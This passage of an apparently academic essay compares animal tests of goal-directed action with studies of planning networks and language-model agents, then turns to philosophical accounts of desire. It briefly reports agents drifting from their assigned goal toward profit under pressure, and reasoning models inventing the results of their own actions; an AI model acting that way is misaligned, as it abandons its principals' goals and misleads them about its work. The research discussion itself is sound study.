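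The researchers then tested whether the planned routes affected behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They then altered the network's activity to represent that it would never use the short route and would start along the long one. In 200 levels where the player had two possible routes, the network solved the level by the long route between 90% and 99% of the time, depending on the layer altered, compared with about 30% for random alterations of similar size. In 200 levels where a box had two possible routes, it did so between 56% and 81% of the time, compared with between 4% and 32% for random alterations. The plan therefore helps cause the network's moves.

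Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, reached a similar conclusion with harder levels. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they altered the network's activity to send a box in a particular new direction, the network moved the box that way 49% of the time. The success rate was 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. The intervention tended to fail when the new push would obviously leave a box stuck. This might mean that the network was sensitive to the result of the push, but the researchers also suggest that the intervention failed because it altered only one square and left the rest of the old plan in place.

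The researchers doubted that the network compared complete plans and chose the one with the highest value. They could not find a value for each plan in the network's activity, and the levels where extra time helped most were not the ones that require the most work from a standard search program. They had low confidence in this conclusion.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. For each direction, certain numbers at each square are high if a box on that square will move that way. They identified 59 sets of these numbers that carry the plan. When they erased what these sets had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 sets reduced it by only 10.5%.

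The plan grows because the network's weights copy activity from one square to the next in the direction of movement. If a box on one square will go right, the weights raise the number for going right on the next square. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and removes it. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. The weights contain part of a model of the game, because they represent where a box will be after each push. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

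### Which trained agents meet the animal criteria

The Sokoban network chooses moves partly because of where they will put the boxes, so it meets much of Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion. DQN's training method does not guarantee anything comparable. But the Sokoban findings are a reason not to infer from a model-free training method that a network has only habits. Bush and colleagues also found that the network planned in levels where walls appeared and disappeared, though it had not encountered such levels in training.

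The network's knowledge of what moves do is probably less flexible than a rat's. Suppose an experimenter created a version of Hershberger's runway by swapping the commands for left and right, so that the player had to head away from a box to reach it. The network would probably do as badly as most of the chicks, because its weights are now fixed and represent a push to the right as moving a box to the right. It has had no practice in learning new effects of its commands during a game.

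The desire criterion is harder to assess. Taufeeque and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the activity along a route works somewhat like a value, since it spreads from targets and the network follows the route with the stronger activity. They conclude that the network pursues a goal through its own internal planning. But training deducted 0.1 points for each step, and the activity along a route does not reflect this penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Since the network prefers short routes without representing the step penalty, an experimenter has no stored penalty to change.

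Deleting a target from the board, or from the network's representation of the board, would presumably change the plan, but it would not count as devaluation. Similarly, a rat that stops pressing a lever because it no longer remembers the pellets has not stopped wanting them. A test of the desire criterion must leave the target in place but remove its value, and the network must have some way to detect the change.

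R-Max meets both criteria as long as its tables can change. If it learns that a reward is gone, it recalculates and chooses differently before trying the old action again. A frozen R-Max has the same structure but would fail, because its table cannot be updated with the new value. Goal-directed action therefore requires both a calculation that uses the outcome's value and a way to learn that the value has changed. A successor system has both, but it can choose wrongly when the route to an outcome changes. Wang's network can learn that a value has changed, since its last reward is one of its inputs, but its choices on the two-step task do not establish whether it uses the outcome's value in a calculation.

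We know more about how the Sokoban player calculates its moves than about whether it could take account of a change in what a target is worth. Engineers could test this by training a similar network on boards with red and blue targets, using a signal to show when red targets score nothing. During training, the signal would appear only on boards where every target is red. They could then show the signal on a board with both colours and a box closer to a red target than to a blue one. If the network planned a route to the blue target on its first attempt, it would have done what Adams and Dickinson's rats did.

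## Whether language agents choose actions for their outcomes

A devaluation test is easy to run on a language agent because an experimenter can tell it that red targets no longer score, which she cannot do with a Sokoban network. The result is harder to interpret, because the agent's underlying model was trained on a great deal of text about how people behave when the thing they were working for becomes worthless. Most experiments so far have addressed related questions, such as whether an agent takes only the steps its goal requires and whether it keeps to that goal under pressure.

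### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model OpenAI released in 2025, finds its way through mazes. They gave the model each maze as a grid of text symbols showing the walls, open squares, goal and model's position, and asked it to take the shortest route. After each move up, down, left or right, the model received the updated grid.

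On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids and 66.6% in the densest mazes across all sizes. Rotating a maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no detectable difference. The model's moves therefore seem to have depended on the maze's layout rather than its appearance on the page, although language models are often sensitive to such details.

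In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. However, it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

Removing the door resembles contingency degradation. With the door in place, the agent can reach the goal only if it has the key, so fetching the key raises its chance of success from 0 to 1. Animal researchers call this difference ΔP. Without the door, the key makes no difference, and ΔP falls to about 0. An agent that fetched the key only to reach the goal should then stop fetching it, and this agent mostly stopped.

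A rat in a contingency test has to revise something it learned by pressing the lever. GPT-OSS-20B was told what keys and doors do, the whole maze was visible, and the runs without a door were separate from the runs with one, so it had nothing to revise. The results show that the model usually works out from a description whether a step is necessary, but not whether it would give up a step it had learned to take.

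Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes fetched the useless key because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key triggered approach much as the sight of food did in Hershberger's chicks. But the instructions for these mazes explained at some length that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, and this may have caused some of the detours. An experimenter could test these explanations by shortening the instructions, or by giving the key's role to an object that no game uses.

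In a third set of mazes, two routes were equally short and one of them passed a key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This is weaker evidence of a habit, because the route past the key was no longer than the other.

### Moves that fit a mistaken map

Norman Malcolm's dog barks up the wrong tree, but its behaviour makes sense if it believes the cat is up there. Arghal and colleagues looked for the same kind of mistake. As with Othello-GPT, they trained a probe on activity inside the network, here to predict what each square of the maze contained. The probe correctly predicted roughly 70% to 76% of squares. The resulting maps placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but missed many walls.

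The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. If the goal is directly above the agent but the map places it to the right, a step to the right is a mistake in the real maze but correct on the map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% on average were correct on the map. The share was 88.4% in mazes with few walls and 37.4% in the densest. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent made many of its mistakes because it represented the maze inaccurately, not because it wasn't trying to reach the goal.

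This result most resembles a test of belief, but the opposite comparison weakens it. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually correct in the real maze (86.6% of the time on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest). Overall, about 87% of the agent's moves were correct in the real maze and 82.5% were correct on the map. If the agent had relied on the map alone, its moves should have fitted the map better than the maze, so it evidently had information that the probe did not recover.

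Part of the problem may be that the researchers reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more of the moves. But this makes a match easier, since more moves count as correct. With only four possible moves, some mistakes will match a map by chance, and the researchers do not report how many.

The decoded map also records where things are, whereas Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion concerns knowledge of what an action does. The agent could always see the whole maze, so it did not have to remember anything it had found out. The researchers had tried hiding parts of the maze until the agent came near them, but the model then revisited the same places and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model at the time, did the same. Newer models may do better,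 but an agent with this weakness could fail a devaluation test only because it did not use what it had discovered about the outcome.

### Reading attitudes from a network

David Chalmers has proposed explaining AI systems by identifying their attitudes to propositions, such as what they believe and want. He calls this *propositional interpretability*, and Arghal and colleagues offer their maps as a step towards it. Identifying these attitudes might let researchers distinguish an agent that is not pursuing a goal from one that is wrong about where the goal is, which they often cannot do from behaviour alone.

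The usual reply is that a network can contain information that has no effect on what it does. To test this, Arghal and colleagues ran the model on pairs of mazes that called for different moves and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying activity at a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, while copying it at all layers at once did. But copying everything the network has stored about another maze is much like giving it that maze to read, so the second result is weak evidence that the decoded map guides the agent.

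The failure at single layers also does not show that the map has no effect, because the network may store the same information in many layers, and the others may make up for the altered one. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, had more success altering scattered information. Their models answered questions about how named things were related. Disturbing a few of the internal links between a name and its place in the pattern of relations implanted "false memories" that changed the models' answers predictably.

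Evidence of a plan inside the network is also mixed. Arghal and colleagues used another probe to predict the agent's coming moves from the network's activity. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. These figures suggest that the network represents something about its later moves, but not that it has settled them, as an intention in Bratman's sense would.

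*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a clearer separation between what an agent represents and what it does. Changing the agents' written reasoning strongly changed their preferences among actions. A probe could decode how decided an agent was from an internal pattern, but editing that pattern did not reliably change the agent's behaviour. Agents also rarely changed their preferred action at the moment they corrected a mistake about their situation. A decoded belief can therefore help to explain an action only if changing the belief changes the action.

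### Having an ability and using it

An agent may do badly because it lacks some ability or because it does not use an ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. Their score is

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is how well the model does, R₀ is how well it would do by acting at random, and R* is how well it would do if it used its relevant abilities fully.

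In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. Its measurements of the blocks are inexact, so it should measure each one several times. To estimate R*, the researchers first ask the model only to find the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate which tower it would build if it made errors of the same size in the main task. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones average 17 cm, and the model's own average 16 cm. The model's score is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures badly even when measuring is its only task can still score 1.

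Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information, usually because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only a little. Developers have since replaced all these models. The researchers could not systematically test models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the results of their own actions.

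Everitt and colleagues describe a low score as a kind of unwillingness, but a model could also score low because it lacks the ability to combine several tasks. A model that measures carefully when that is its only task may lose track of its measurements when it also has to plan a tower.

A model can score highly without being goal-directed in the animal researchers' sense. A model that measured every block 20 times out of habit would score close to 1, and might go on measuring after its user said the tower's height no longer mattered. A rat that presses a lever out of overtrained habit also works hard. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with a related measure, which counts how many measurements a model takes before it stops. Language models can get stuck repeating an output, so the count does not distinguish persistence from habit.

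### Going back to an earlier goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, asked four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) to manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then came under pressure from news stories and emails to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but was never ordered to change.

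The researchers scored drift as the drop in the share of its budget that an agent spent on suitable stocks when it was under pressure, so a drop from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. All the agents drifted much less when the instructions stressed that the stated goal was their only one.

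Another version of the experiment comes closer to devaluation. The agent had to pursue profit first, as a means to reducing emissions later. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to return to cutting emissions and sell its stocks in heavy polluters. Profit then no longer served the purpose for which the agent had pursued it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in any of 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini's drifted substantially after only 16. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at ceasing to buy them.

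Longer periods of seeking profit led to more drift, much as longer training makes a rat more likely to keep pressing for food it no longer wants. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole period with meaningless text of the same length. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, agents drifted more as the number of these messages grew. The agents seem to have been continuing the pattern of their earlier replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

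If they are right, a language agent can acquire something like a habit during one conversation without any change to its weights. Unlike a rat's habit, it would disappear if the transcript were deleted.

The agents that passed may not have considered what profit was for. Their instructions told them in advance to change course when the fund reached a certain size, so they could pass by doing as they were told. A rat in a devaluation test gets no instruction about which lever to press after its food becomes unpleasant. An agent that failed might not have noticed that the fund had grown large enough, since it had to use a tool to check.

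At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. Across the four models, the goals they stated corresponded closely to the goals they pursued. This is some evidence that a language agent's words and actions are related. But an agent that has just bought a lot of oil stocks can name a goal that fits those purchases after the fact. To show that the stated goal influences the purchases, an experimenter would have to ask for it earlier and see whether it predicts a change in what the agent buys.

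Newer models have replaced the four models tested. The test was already too easy for the best of the four, and Arike and colleagues advised against using it to compare later models.

### Actions that follow the relevant information

A simpler requirement is that an agent's action should change when the information that ought to decide it changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested this with choices among six responses, including option A, option B, refusing, and putting off the decision. A program determined the correct response before each trial and hid it from the model.

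Jia tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B, and scored 126,000 responses from each. In all 240 combinations of model, program and type of task, the agents did better with the right information than with information from a different case. When Jia removed the deciding information from the largest Qwen model's input, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. The newer gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max showed a similar dependence on that information. A version of the measure also helped predict whether models would find the right file to change in 300 real software problems. It raised the accuracy of the predictions from 0.873 to 0.935, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

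The models were therefore not just giving their usual response. But the information that decided the response did not have to be about the response's outcome. In one experiment, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max received only the deciding information, which contained the code for the correct response, and were correct every time. When the information came from a different case, gpt-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and qwen3-max 53.3%. A model could do this by copying the code. AlexNet's labels also change with the picture, although AlexNet does not choose them for their outcomes. Jia does not claim that the models are agents.

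An experimenter could test whether outcomes affect a model's choices by telling it which prize each option brings and separately changing what one of the prizes is worth. The model would then have to combine the two facts to choose correctly.

### What a language model has read

Even if the model chose correctly, it might be writing what its training text makes likely. Novels, textbooks and psychology papers all describe people who stop working for things that have lost their value. This explanation doesn't apply to rats, which don't learn from text. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) call it the *extrapolation explanation* in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* They discuss whether we can learn about psychiatric conditions in people by studying machines, but the problem also affects tests of goal-directed action.

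Schulz and Scheuber's main example is a study in which GPT-4 answered an anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read a story about a traumatic event, then fell after it read a relaxation exercise. They showed the same texts to three models from other developers and asked what a person would score. These models predicted the rise, the fall and the approximate size of each. GPT-4's answers may therefore reflect only what people have written about anxiety. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 published studies and found that none of those on text-trained machines included a test that ruled out this explanation.

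The prediction test works only if the other models can read what caused the change. For changes caused by training that altered the weights, Schulz and Scheuber propose using a *told copy*, a copy of the model from before the training that reads a description of the training instead of undergoing it. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the training may have had no effect beyond what reading about it would have. If it behaves differently, the training did something that the description did not, provided that the copy can use such descriptions.

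How much the extrapolation explanation matters depends on what we want to know. Schulz and Scheuber ask whether a machine shares a process with people. The machine's answers are poor evidence of this if anyone could predict them from books. But Schulz and Scheuber add that such answers don't show that the machine lacks the process, because a machine that had it would give the same answers. The animal account requires less. A model chooses for the outcome if it works out what each option would bring and what that is now worth, and chooses accordingly, even if it learned to reason this way from books.

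The greater danger for the animal account is that a model might take a shortcut and respond to the word "worthless" by abandoning whatever it was doing. Suppose the command "dax" earns blue vouchers, "wug" earns green ones, and an agent has been using "dax". The agent should switch to "wug" if a user says that blue vouchers are now worthless, but keep using "dax" if she says that green ones are. A model that reacted only to the word would switch in both cases.

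Using invented commands and vouchers also means that no published text contains the answer. Qin and colleagues give some reason to think that a large model could still succeed. They found that models with more than about ten billion weights inferred unstated relationships, even among things with invented names. The models mostly stored links between pairs of things and combined them when needed to answer a question. To pass a devaluation test, a model would similarly have to combine the link from the command to the voucher with the voucher's present value.

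A correct choice could still reflect a character the model is playing, so the experimenter should also vary the role described in the instructions. Familiar tests, like familiar outcomes, are less useful than new ones because the model's training data may have covered them. Schulz and Scheuber cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3's choices showed signs of planning, but its training data may have included descriptions of similar tasks, and Akam and colleagues had already shown that fixed habits can produce choices that look planned.

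### Telling an agent and letting it find out

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for a language agent to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be poor at choosing actions for their outcomes, or they may form excessively strong habits. In the experiment, an agent learns by reward which response to give to each of several cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless and tests both copies without feedback.

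Schulz and Scheuber also propose asking the agent which outcome each response earns, and silencing whatever part of the network links a cue directly to a response. The two explanations make different predictions about an agent that keeps responding for the worthless outcome:

| | Weak control by outcomes | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| When does it keep responding? | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
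| Does it know what each response earns? | Poorly | Well |
| What happens when the direct link is silenced? | It keeps responding | It stops |

Schulz and Scheuber think the test in the last row, silencing part of the network, would be the most informative. A model could imitate the other results because books describe how habits form, but silencing part of the network doesn't change the text the model reads, so the text would give it no cue to imitate the result. However, researchers can rarely find separate parts for habits and goal-directed control in present-day models. Schulz and Scheuber say the experiment has not been run.

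In their design, the experimenter can make the outcome worthless either by telling the agent that it is or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so. Telling the agent is simple, and researchers do the same with human volunteers. But it tests whether the agent can use a statement about value, which is the ability we should most expect from a system trained on text. The statement also comes close to an instruction, since a helpful assistant that reads "blue vouchers are now worthless" may conclude that the user wants it to stop earning them.

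Letting the agent discover for itself that an outcome has become worthless is closer to the experiments on rats, but it is easy to do badly. As with DQN, a frozen agent may be unable to detect an unannounced drop in reward to zero, and one that is still training may simply relearn its choices from earning nothing. The agent therefore has to encounter the worthless outcome outside the choice task. For example, it could try to spend its blue vouchers in a shop and have them refused before it next chooses between "dax" and "wug".

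This does not fully rule out the extrapolation explanation. If the refusals are still in the text the agent reads, another model could read them too and predict what a sensible person would do next. The experimenter could avoid this problem by training the agent on the refusals until its weights changed and then testing it in a new conversation, with a told copy for comparison.

Being told about something can affect people differently from experiencing or observing it. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some volunteers received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups showed a fear response when they could see the face clearly. When the face appeared too briefly to notice consciously, only the volunteers who had received a shock or watched someone receive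 one showed the response.

Language models may show a similar difference. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) examines a pattern of activity in the small model Qwen3-4B that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones when the text had announced which was coming. Without an announcement, the pattern kept only 24% of its strength, or 40% after the researchers had trained the model with rewards in a maze. A model may therefore respond much less to a loss than to the announcement of one.

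*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a way to give a model good or bad news without words. As the model explored a maze, an experimenter would alter its internal activity after each move, in one direction when it found gold and the opposite when it found mould. If the model learned to seek gold, she would reverse the two signals and see whether its preference changed. This would avoid the problem of announcements, but the model would revisit the gold and the mould as it learned, so its preference could change through ordinary relearning.

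Other experiments change whether an action works. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gives an agent several groups of tools that do the same job, then changes which group is reliable without telling the agent. An agent that kept using tools that had become unreliable would resemble a rat acting out of habit. But an agent that switched might only be reacting to each failure, as a rat does when its lever still delivers unpleasant food during the test.

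Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on the same answers, in the same order and with the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster, so the contingency had some lasting effect on the weights. To run a contingency test like the one Balleine and Dickinson gave their rats, Schulz would have to start rewarding that copy regardless of its answer and see whether it gave the previously rewarded answer less often.

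## Whether a represented goal is a desire

The agent that planned the Valentine's Day party in Smallville had its goal written in English in a file. A rat that presses a lever for pellets has no written goal, so researchers have to infer what its goal is by devaluing the pellets and seeing whether it still presses. An agent with a readable goal might therefore seem closer than the rat to having a desire.

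According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin argues in "The agency in language agents" that representing its goals brings a language agent closer to desire than animals or ordinary reinforcement learning systems, whose goals are only implicit in their rewards. The description of goals as implicit fits DQN well, since it stores a value for each move but no record of what the move is for. It fits rats less well, because a rat that presses a lever less once pellets have made it ill must represent the pellets somehow, even if we can't put what it represents into a sentence. A language agent's written goal does tell us exactly what the agent is supposed to bring about, whereas Stich could not be that exact about Fido and his bone.

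We can't tell whether an agent wants a result just from the fact that it represents that result as a goal. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, holds that desires involving feeling are quite different from goal states, and that many philosophers confuse the two.

### The man who turns on radios

Philosophers usually use an example from Warren Quinn (1993) to separate wanting something from merely being disposed to bring it about. Radioman turns on every radio he finds off, but he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss develop the example in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. Their Radioman acts intentionally. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired with explosives. Turning them on serves no further purpose of his, and he feels no attraction to it.

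Quinn thought this state gave Radioman no reason to turn on a radio. It might explain why he reaches for the switch, but it doesn't make the action reasonable. This is awkward for the belief-desire account, which says that beliefs and desires both cause an intentional action and make it reasonable. Radioman's state combines with his beliefs to cause what he does, just as Larry's wish for a haircut combines with his beliefs to cause him to go to the barber. If Quinn is right, either the state is not a desire or desires don't always make actions reasonable.

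Smithies and Weiss argue that Radioman's disposition is not a desire. If he asked himself why he was doing this, he would find nothing in favor of doing it. He would even have to watch his own behavior to learn that he had the disposition. They hold that someone has a reason to act only if reflection would make it rational for her to believe that she has one, so Radioman has no reason. Since they also think that desires give us reasons, they conclude that he has no desire. On their view, to desire something is to be disposed to feel attracted to it, or averse to going without it, and Radioman lacks such feelings. So a language agent that felt nothing would have no desires, whatever goals its file contained.

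Butlin instead thinks the problem is that Radioman's state is too isolated from everything else he cares about, and that human desires typically do much more than combine with beliefs to produce suitable actions. Quinn's description leaves out both the feelings and the connections, so our reaction to it can't show which of them desire needs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest the case of someone who acts purely out of duty, which keeps the connections but drops the pleasure. A man who visits a difficult uncle because he promised to seems to want to keep his promise, though he gets no pleasure from doing so. Smithies and Weiss could answer that he would feel bad about breaking it.

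The tests from animal research also give odd results for Radioman. If the switches stopped working, he would presumably stop flipping them and try something else, so he would meet Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion. But it is hard to see how an experimenter could devalue a radio for him. Static would make no difference, since he never cared about the sound. A rat's pellets can lose their value because illness or a full stomach makes the rat want them less.

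### Butlin's conditions on desire

Butlin requires an agent to use its desires in practical reasoning. According to the slides, this means that whatever selects the agent's actions must count as succeeding when those actions serve the agent's objectives and as failing when they don't. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the language model inside a generative agent already reasons in this way when it writes a plan. Butlin is less sure, because the model's original training gave it the function of predicting text.

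If the party planner's file described it as a hopeless host, a good prediction of what it would write would be a bad plan, perhaps one that leaves out the invitations. The plan would fail as practical reasoning, but if the model's only function is to predict, it has made no mistake. Butlin allows that training may also have given the model the narrower function of responding to a stated goal with outputs that serve it. Only research on what models have learned can establish whether it has. Training by reward makes that function more likely, because the reward can depend on what the output achieved.

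Butlin also requires desires to arise and change through processes that tend to make them fit together. The slides list several. The same reward signals can shape all of a creature's desires, frustration can lead it to revise desires that conflict, and its activities can strengthen some desires and let others fade. People can also reflect on a desire and endorse or repress it. Suppose a woman wants to write a novel and also wants to go out every evening. After six months without writing a page, she is annoyed enough to stay in more often, and finds she misses the company less than she expected. Her desires may still conflict, but each has affected the other.

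According to the slides, generative agents fail this condition because their designers fix their goals and the agents reflect only on their memories. If a designer gave the party planner a second goal, to spend every evening alone, the program would keep both sentences. But this verdict may be premature, because those memories include an agent's conclusions about its own values, which affect its later plans. After several unpleasant parties, an agent might record that it values quiet and begin to plan fewer of them. An experimenter could run the town for longer to find out whether such a note could outweigh the original goal.

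### Reasoning towards a goal without being drawn to it

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude Radioman by using the distinction between a mere disposition and genuine attraction from Heathwood (2019), *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* They count an agent as attracted to an action if reasoning about its basic goals produced the disposition to perform it. By this test, the party planner would be attracted to sending invitations, but an addict would not be attracted to injecting a drug, because the drug has hijacked the process that normally produces desires.

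Radioman himself is a problem for this test. Suppose he sees a radio on a high shelf and works out that he needs a ladder to turn it on. He has reasoned from his basic goal to a means, so by this test he is genuinely attracted to fetching the ladder, even though he sees nothing good in turning the radio on.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's test also fits Heathwood's own examples poorly. A smoker resolves to quit and spends a miserable month craving cigarettes, although throughout it he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke. Heathwood's solution is that satisfying this kind of desire does not make a life go better. But the smoker reached the desire to quit by reasoning about his health, so the test would count it as genuine attraction. In another example, you long for the last slice of pizza but tell your friend to take it, because you think that is the selfless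 thing to do. You reached that choice by reasoning, even though what attracts you is the pizza.

The suggestion therefore identifies actions that an agent has thought about rather than what appeals to it. Better tests may be possible. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* argues that several existing accounts of genuine desire do not match our judgements about cases, and proposes two new accounts. On both, AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all. That would make the distinction less of an obstacle for language agents, but it leaves open whether a goal in a file is a desire.

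### Necessary for desire or typical of people

Butlin's conditions may describe human desires accurately without being part of what desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces desire by describing its common effects. If Nora desires tea, she will typically make some, and feel an urge for it if she has to wait. A state with only some of these effects might still be a desire.

The requirement about how desires arise is the easier one to doubt. A woman might wake up after a blow to the head wanting to learn the piano. She enjoys practising, gives up other things for it and is disappointed when she plays badly. No process that promotes coherence gave her this desire, but it would be strange to deny that she wants to play. Radioman's case doesn't support the requirement either. Even if he had acquired his state through years of ordinary learning, it would look no more like a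 desire if it was still cut off from everything else he cares about. His case is better evidence that a desire must be open to influence from the person's other desires while the person has it.

Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms that make their representations cohere, a claim related to Butlin's condition. Philosophers who look for real representations inside a system usually say little about whether its goals form a coherent set, although this is central to theories like Dennett's. If Shea is right, there is a reason for Butlin's condition besides excluding language agents, though some agents may still lack these mechanisms.

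A rat is a useful test case because most people would say that a hungry rat wants food, but not that it reviews its desires. Whether it engages in practical reasoning depends on what we count as reasoning. A rat that passes the devaluation test chooses to press the lever because of what pressing brings, and that choice is a mistake if pressing brings nothing the rat wants. This seems to meet the condition stated in the slides. If reasoning means drawing a conclusion from premises, the rat may not qualify, since associations might explain its behavior.

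The rat meets most of the coherence condition too. Its desires change with experience, as when it learns to dislike a food that made it ill, and shared reward signals shape them. But it can't endorse or repress a desire on reflection. If every process on Butlin's list is required, rats have no desires. It is more plausible to read the list as examples of processes that can make desires coherent, in which case his conditions apply well beyond people.

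Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's 2014 theory attributes desires to rats more directly. It holds that to desire something is for one's brain to treat it as a reward, which means that getting it can drive learning. Radioman's disposition is not enough for a desire in this sense. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) explains that the brain learns from the difference between expected and received reward, much as DQN does. In humans and other mammals, a midbrain circuit that uses dopamine does this. Pober thinks desires belong with the expectation of reward, not with what an animal finds rewarding once it has it.

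Balleine's results seem to favour Pober, since his hungry rats did not press more for a new food until they had eaten it while hungry. Before then, they did not expect the food to be more rewarding when they were hungry, although it would have been. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin has used such experiments on incentive learning to argue that hunger is not itself a desire. Hunger is a basic drive, and the rat still has to acquire a desire for the new food.

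Reward theories rank the rat above the language agent as a candidate for having desires, reversing the order that the agent's written goal suggested. The party planner's file names an outcome, but the program has no reward signal for a successful party. DQN had a reward signal during training, but it does not represent what the rewards were for. The rat has both a reward signal and a representation of the outcome. It may also have the feelings that Smithies and Weiss require, since Butlin regards Dickinson and Balleine's research as particularly good evidence that rats have conscious feelings about what happens to them.

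### When separate drives are not enough

If hunger is only a drive, an animal might manage with a set of drives and no desires. Kim Sterelny thought drives could sometimes replace desires in our explanations. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett notes that Sterelny gives preferences much less space than belief-like states. Spurrett thinks animals benefit from preferences because each can use its one body in many ways.

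He asks us to imagine an animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with one part for drinking, another for scratching and so on. Its activities would not compete for the same limbs, but it would be enormous and would carry parts it hardly ever used. Real animals use the same limbs for many purposes. A dog, for example, can't walk and scratch at the same time, so something has to settle which comes first.

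An animal might select among competing actions without preferences, through a fixed hierarchy of reflexes or by switching between modes such as resting, foraging and fleeing. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they come across, including other slugs' eggs. While laying their own eggs, they release a hormone that keeps the mouth from moving, so they don't have to value the eggs above a meal to avoid eating them.

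Arrangements like these work less well when actions have many different kinds of benefits and drawbacks. A thirsty animal may have to weigh a distant pond against nearby food and the risk of meeting a predator on the way. Spurrett takes preferences to be states that rank the available actions, given the animal's needs and surroundings, by converting everything at stake into a common currency. Researchers have found such rankings in the circuits that control eye movements, where activity reflects how much reward the animal has learned to expect from looking at each target.

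Spurrett adds that preferences do not require beliefs. Model-free reinforcement learning ranks actions without a stored model of the world, so DQN could have a simple desire-like state and no beliefs at all. He urges some caution because programmers often solve part of the problem in advance, for example by giving a chess program the position of every piece. This concern applies less to DQN, which had to work from the pixels.

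A language agent may have the opposite profile, with a lot of information but little ranking of goals. An agent whose only task is to repair a website must choose how to do it, but never has to decide how much the repair is worth. The residents of Smallville do have to weigh one goal against another, since they can't work and host a party in the same hour. Their program prompts the model for a plan but stores no values, so they have stable preferences only if the model makes similar trade-offs each time. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) offers some evidence that models can be this consistent. In one experiment, the choices models made while moving through a virtual environment generally correlated well with the preferences they had stated.

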